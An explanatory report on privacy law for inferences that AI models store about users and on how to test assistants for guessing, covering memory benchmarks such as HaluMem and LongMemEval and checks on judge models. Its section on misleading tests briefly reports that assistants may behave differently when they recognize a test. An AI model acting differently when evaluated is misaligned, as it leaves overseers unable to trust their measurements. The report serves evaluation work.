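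The ICO applies the same approach to AI in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, which tells organizations to mark such outputs as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts" and to record where the data came from and which system drew the inference. This is close to a provenance label, so a designer who stores such labels for technical reasons already records much of this information.

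The ICO has taken a narrower view of sensitive inferences than the Court of Justice. Its guidance treats an inference as sensitive data if the organization can draw it with reasonable certainty. An "educated guess" doesn't count unless the organization makes it deliberately or treats the person differently because of it. A surname in a contact list is therefore not automatically data about ethnicity. An assistant that saves "User is probably Hindu" to suggest recipes is processing sensitive data under both the ICO's view and the Court's.

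The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behavior, attitudes or abilities. In Opinion No. 20-303 (2022), the state's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to see the inferences a business has generated internally, even if it drew them from public records. The business doesn't have to reveal its method if the method is a trade secret.

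A Californian can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information and to limit its use of sensitive information that it processes to infer things about her. The right to deletion may not cover inferences, because it applies to information the business collected from the consumer, and a company could argue that it produced the inference itself. The act applies only to businesses that exceed a certain size or trade heavily in data, so a small developer may fall outside it.

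### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects inferences less well than the data people provide. For example, the right to move data to another service covers only data the person provided. Predictions are also hard to correct, because nobody can yet show that they are false.

"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right covering high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and that the method is accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable without having to prove it false.

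Unlike the accuracy duty, the proposal could cover Target's pregnancy score even if every prediction had been right, because using lotion purchases to infer pregnancy for advertising might fail the first test. The proposal would also let a user contest a prediction she can't yet disprove, such as "likely to quit her job within a year".

Other scholars doubt that individual rights of this kind protect people well enough. Solow-Niederman's *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) points out that companies draw inferences about one person from data about many others, who have no say in it. Even if a user deletes her history, a model can still infer facts about her from data about similar people. Solove's *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) argues that the law should regulate harmful uses of data instead of singling out sensitive data, because almost any data can reveal something sensitive.

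A duty to show that inferences are reasonable would also be hard to apply, because "reasonable" is vague and an assistant draws inferences in nearly every reply, so no company could justify each one in advance. Limiting the duty to high-risk inferences helps, but someone still has to decide which ones those are. For an assistant, a workable rule would be to apply the duty when it saves a sensitive trait, since saving happens less often than inferring and leaves a record that a regulator can inspect.

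### What the rules imply for a stored guess

Suppose the assistant saved "User is pregnant" after the questions about cocktails, cheese and nausea, and she never told it so. The rules would apply to the note as follows:

| Rule | What it implies for the note |
|---|---|
| GDPR, definition of personal data | The note is her personal data even if it is false, so she can ask for a copy |
| GDPR, accuracy | The note must show that it is a guess, and the company must correct or erase it if it learns that she isn't pregnant |
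| GDPR, sensitive categories | The company needs her explicit consent or another exception, however well it labels the note |
| GDPR, right to object | If the company relies on legitimate interests, it must stop using the note when she objects, unless it has compelling reasons |
| ICO guidance | The note must say that it is a guess and how the system reached it, and drawing it deliberately brings in the rules on health data |
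| California's privacy act | She can see the note and have it corrected, but may not be able to have it deleted |
| Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal (not law) | The company would have to justify inferring pregnancy from recipe questions before it did so |

Labelling the note as a guess satisfies the rules on accuracy but not those on sensitive data. Getting consent to save it is awkward, because asking "May I remember that you're pregnant?" reveals the guess. The assistant can avoid this by asking a general question when the user first turns memory on, such as whether it may save health details she shares. It can then save the pregnancy if she mentions it, and until then it can warn her about the cheese without saving anything.

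## Testing whether an assistant guesses too much

To find out how often an assistant guesses, a tester has to watch it work rather than ask it. In AGENTHABIT, models' descriptions of their own behavior matched what they most often did on only about half of the measures. The test must also include requests that already contain all the necessary information, because otherwise an assistant that asked a question every time would get a perfect score.

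### Requests in pairs

A simple design uses pairs of requests that differ only in whether the user has supplied one fact:

1. Write a request that depends on a fact about the user, and supply the fact: "Plan a weekend in the Lake District for me. I don't drive."
2. Copy the request and delete the fact, including from any memory, file or earlier message that the assistant can read.
3. Have a second person read both versions. They should be unable to work out the fact from the incomplete one, and the complete one should lack nothing else that matters.
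4. Run each version several times, each time in a new conversation with the memory reset.
5. Label every reply, and count guesses, needless questions and correct answers separately.

The supplied fact should be unusual. If the complete request said "I'll have a car", an assistant that ignored this would probably still produce a suitable plan, because most such plans assume a car.

The second reader is worth the trouble. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found that 29 of the 113 tasks in one benchmark left a requirement unstated, even though the benchmark's authors had written the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. If a supposedly complete request has a gap like that, the tester may count a reasonable question as needless.

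The same reply can be good or bad depending on the version:

| What the assistant does | Fact missing | Fact supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a value without comment | Guess | Correct if it matches what the user said |
| Uses a value and says it is assumed | Flagged assumption | Needless hedge |
| Asks for the fact | Useful question | Needless question |
| Says it doesn't know, or leaves a blank | Abstention | Needless abstention |

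The labelers need a rule for what counts as a question. *AM-Bench* (2026), which compares runs on incomplete requests with three runs on the complete version, counts any explicit request to the user for information or permission that the task needs, even if the assistant carries on without waiting for an answer. It doesn't count doubts in the model's private reasoning or optional follow-ups unrelated to the task. In a test of guessing, an assistant that books a hotel based on a guess and then asks about the car should be labeled as both guessing and asking.

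Testers should count flagged assumptions separately rather than score each one as a success, because stating an assumption doesn't always lead to a good answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave vague queries to research agents, which search the web and write reports. In three of four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no awareness that details were missing. This doesn't show that flagging does harm, because the agents may have noticed the missing details that mattered most.

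### Two assistants compared

Suppose a tester writes 100 pairs and runs two assistants on them, with these results:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing: guesses | 30 | 5 |
| Fact missing: asks | 70 | 95 |
| Fact supplied: asks needlessly | 5 | 40 |
| Fact supplied: answers correctly | 95 | 60 |

Suppose also that 60 percent of the guesses are wrong, that each question costs the user 1 unit of bother, and that each wrong guess costs *W*. Assistant A makes 18 wrong guesses and asks 75 questions, while B makes 3 wrong guesses and asks 135:

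$$\text{A: } 18W + 75 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 3W + 135$$

If the penalty for an error is 10, A's total penalty is 255 and B's is 165, so B is better. If the penalty for an error is 2, A's total is 111 and B's is 141, so A is better. They tie when the penalty for an error is 4.

A single score would hide this trade-off, as it would with ChatGPT Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A score that adds up good behavior would always favor A, which behaves well on 165 of the 200 requests, compared with 155 for B. A score that counts only guesses would always favor B. With separate counts, each designer can use their own value of *W*.

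They also let a designer adjust for how often facts are missing in real use. The test has equal numbers of complete and incomplete requests, but real traffic may not. If only one request in ten lacked a needed fact, the total penalty for 100 requests would be about 30 with A and 49 with B, even with each error counted as 10, because B would mostly question users who had already given the needed facts. At that weight, B is better only when more than about 22 percent of requests lack a needed fact.

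Deleting the fact makes A ask 65 more questions per hundred and B 55 more, so A responds slightly better to missing information. A designer should try telling A to ask more readily and rerun the test before choosing B for a high-stakes job.

Chance affects all these counts. For *x* guesses in *n* requests, with *p* = *x*/*n*, the usual 95 percent interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

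For A's 30 guesses in 100, this gives an interval of about 21 to 39 percent. An assistant that guessed on 35 of the same requests might be no worse than A, but B, which guessed on 5, clearly guesses less often. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many requests. Running the same 100 requests twice is less informative than running 200 different ones, because an assistant that guesses on a request once will often guess on it again. Repeats still help find requests on which the assistant guesses only some of the time.

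### HaluMem: finding the step that failed

When an assistant with a memory gets a fact about its user wrong, the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose a user, Barbara, mentions a promotion to senior researcher, and the assistant later gives her old job title. The assistant may never have saved the promotion, may have saved it without replacing the old note, or may have had the right note but given a different answer.

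HaluMem, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2025, tests these steps separately. The researchers listed the 14,948 facts that a memory system should handle over the simulated users' conversations. They ran the checks after each relevant conversation instead of waiting until the end:

- **Extraction:** They compared the system's new notes with the list, to find missing facts and false notes.
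- **Updating:** For each fact that had changed, they fetched the ten closest notes and checked whether the new version had replaced the old one.
- **Question answering:** They gave GPT-4o the 20 notes closest to a question and had it write an answer. They then classed the answer as correct, hallucinated (wrong or invented) or omitted (missing because the notes lacked the fact).

Of the 3,467 questions, 828 ask about details the user never mentioned, and another 769 contain a false premise that contradicts something the user said. Almost half the questions therefore test whether the system will go along with something it has no evidence for. These are the results for the shorter version of the test, in percent:

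| System | Facts saved | Updates correct | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated | Answers omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 24.5 | 54.7 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 16.4 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 5.2 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |

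Memobase saved the fewest facts and gave the most hallucinated answers, so GPT-4o invented things even with a nearly empty memory. All the systems did better on questions about unmentioned details and false premises than on questions that required combining facts, following changes or applying a preference to a new situation.

A longer version adds unrelated exchanges about mathematics and general knowledge until each user's history reaches about a million tokens. On this version, Mem0 saved only 3.2 percent of the facts. Its hallucinated answers fell from 19.2 to 17.3 percent, but its omitted answers rose from 27.8 to 54.6 percent. Low hallucination rates are also misleading in the update test, where every system hallucinated in under 2 percent of updates, mainly because most systems missed most of the updates.

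*MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health care, reports hallucination as a share of wrong answers, which can also mislead. A system with 10 errors, all confident inventions, scores 100 percent. One with 100 errors, 50 of them inventions, scores 50 percent and looks better, although it invented five times as many answers.

HaluMem's ranking calls for some caution because several of its authors also created MemOS, the top-ranked system, and because GPT-4o graded its own answers. Later systems report better results, though not always under the same conditions. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1 percent correct answers and 10.2 percent hallucinated ones, but it uses a newer model and copies the other systems' scores from the HaluMem paper. *MemReader* (2026) raised the share of facts saved to 96.6 percent and correct updates to 94.6 percent,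 yet MemOS still answered questions better. Saving facts correctly is evidently not enough if the system can't find the right one later. HaluMem doesn't grade that search separately, but *EvalMem* (2026) does, and found that it was the step most often at fault.

### LongMemEval and its 30 unanswerable questions

The test that developers of memory systems quote most readily is still an older one, *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 500 questions about facts that simulated users mention in passing. For example, a user might reveal that they have bought a car by asking for help with car insurance. Thirty of the questions depend on something the user never said, and the right response is to say that the information is missing.

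In August 2024, human testers put 97 of the questions to ChatGPT after a few short conversations. Using GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 58 percent correctly, compared with 92 percent when GPT-4o could read the conversations directly. Scores have since risen. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) reports 92.6 percent on the full set for Yadav's own system, and *EnSIMem* (2026) reports 92.8 percent under each of two judge models.

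Such scores measure the whole setup, not just the memory system. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) used other models to write the answers, with their reasoning switched off, and its leading entries scored only 57 to 67 percent. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) ran five memory systems with the same answering model, and the systems scored 51 to 73 percent.

The overall score also barely reflects how often a system guesses. Only 30 questions, 6 percent of the test, are unanswerable, so a system that invented an answer to all of them could still score 94 percent. Yadav's system got 28 of the 30 right, and three comparison setups got 27, 28 and 29. With so few questions, 28 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 79 to 98 percent, so these results can't show which system guesses least.

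Goel and colleagues also tested an assistant with no memory. It got all 30 unanswerable questions right, but only 6.8 percent of the whole test. The real memory systems answered 77 to 87 percent of the 30 correctly. The abstention score alone would rank the assistant that knew nothing about its user first, which is the reason for pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable one.

### Checking the judge model

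Nobody wants to label thousands of replies by hand, so most of these tests use a judge model. Before relying on one, a tester should check it against people:

1. Draw a random sample of replies, with extra examples of any rare label.
2. Have at least two people label them independently, without seeing the judge's labels.
3. Measure how well the people agree with each other. If they often disagree, the labeling rules need work before the judge does.
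4. Settle the disagreements and compare the judge with the result, one label at a time.
5. Repeat the check whenever the judge model or its instructions change.

Raw agreement can look impressive when one label is common. Suppose people mark 10 of 100 replies as guesses. A judge that never marks anything as a guess agrees with them 90 percent of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

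$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its labels at random, in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. For the useless judge, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. A second judge finds 7 of the 10 guesses and wrongly flags 3 other replies. It agrees with people 94 percent of the time, and chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67.

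For AGENTHABIT, Song and colleagues had three people label 17 runs on all 23 behaviors, which gave 364 labels with a human majority. They compared four candidate judges and chose Qwen3.8-27B, which agreed with the majority on 83.5 percent of labels and had a kappa of 0.83. Kappa is so close to raw agreement that chance agreement must have been only about 4 percent. That suggests they pooled the labels for all 23 behaviors, since a random label would then usually belong to the wrong behavior. For a single behavior with chance agreement of 40 percent, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.73. A tester who cares about guessing should calculate kappa for the guessing label alone. The final figure should come from fresh examples, because picking the best of four judges on one sample partly selects for luck.

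A judge's errors also shrink the differences between assistants. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of guesses and wrongly flags 10 percent of other replies. On the incomplete requests, it would report about 31 guesses for assistant A, close to the true 30, but 13.5 for B instead of 5. If the tester knows both error rates from the human check, the true rate is roughly

$$\frac{\text{reported rate} - 0.1}{0.8 - 0.1}$$

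which gives back 30 and 5 percent.

A judge that checks for guessing also needs the whole conversation, because it can miss invented details if it only compares answers with a short reference answer. Wu and colleagues' judge used short reference answers, though it agreed with human experts more than 97 percent of the time. When Yadav gave a judge the full conversations from another memory test, LoCoMo, it rejected many of one system's answers that it had accepted earlier. In a review of 30 of these answers, 25 had added an unsupported detail, most often an exact date where the user had said only "last week".

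### How a test can mislead

**An assistant may behave differently when it recognizes a test.** Models in the December 2026 study of changed preferences scored much higher when the test looked like an ordinary conversation. Test requests should look like real ones, including typing errors. Testers should also compare the results with a sample of real conversations whose users have agreed to this use.

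**Simulated users may answer too readily.** A language model playing the user has the missing fact in its instructions and keeps answering however many questions it gets, which makes asking look more useful than it is with real users. Song and colleagues cite evidence that agents behave quite differently when users withhold information or grow impatient, so they modeled their simulated users' writing and feedback on real conversations. *AM-Bench* estimates the benefit of a question by using the result of the complete request, which assumes the user would answer fully and correctly. Some simulated users should say "I don't know", answer a different question or leave.

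**A test's instructions may change how much the assistant guesses.** MirageBench told models to be specific, which encourages them to make things up. *Memanto* (2026) took its LongMemEval prompts from a set designed partly to stop models from refusing to answer ambiguous questions. Testers should use the same instructions as the finished product.

**The judge may come from the same model family as the assistants it grades.** Judges tend to score models from their own family a few points higher. AGENTHABIT's judge is a Qwen model, and so are several of the models it graded, although it didn't see their names. *MGMem* (2026) used the same Qwen model to write and grade the answers in one check, and acknowledges that the check is not independent of the judge. Using a second judge from another company shows whether the ranking depends on the first.

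**A test may give credit for lucky guesses.** On BEAM, another memory test, Goel and colleagues' assistant with no memory passed 78 to 83 percent of the questions about following a user's preferences. It couldn't have known the preferences, so its ordinary answers must have suited them by chance. Running the test with the memory switched off shows how many points an assistant can earn without any evidence about the user.

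An assistant that never knew a fact can also appear to have deleted it. Goel and colleagues checked whether assistants still revealed a fact after the user had asked them to delete it, and the assistant with no memory passed 94 of 100 checks. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the assistant had known the fact beforehand, which reduced the no-memory assistant's score to zero. By that measure, the best system, their own prototype, carried out 47 of 100 deletions, and three of the other four carried out none.
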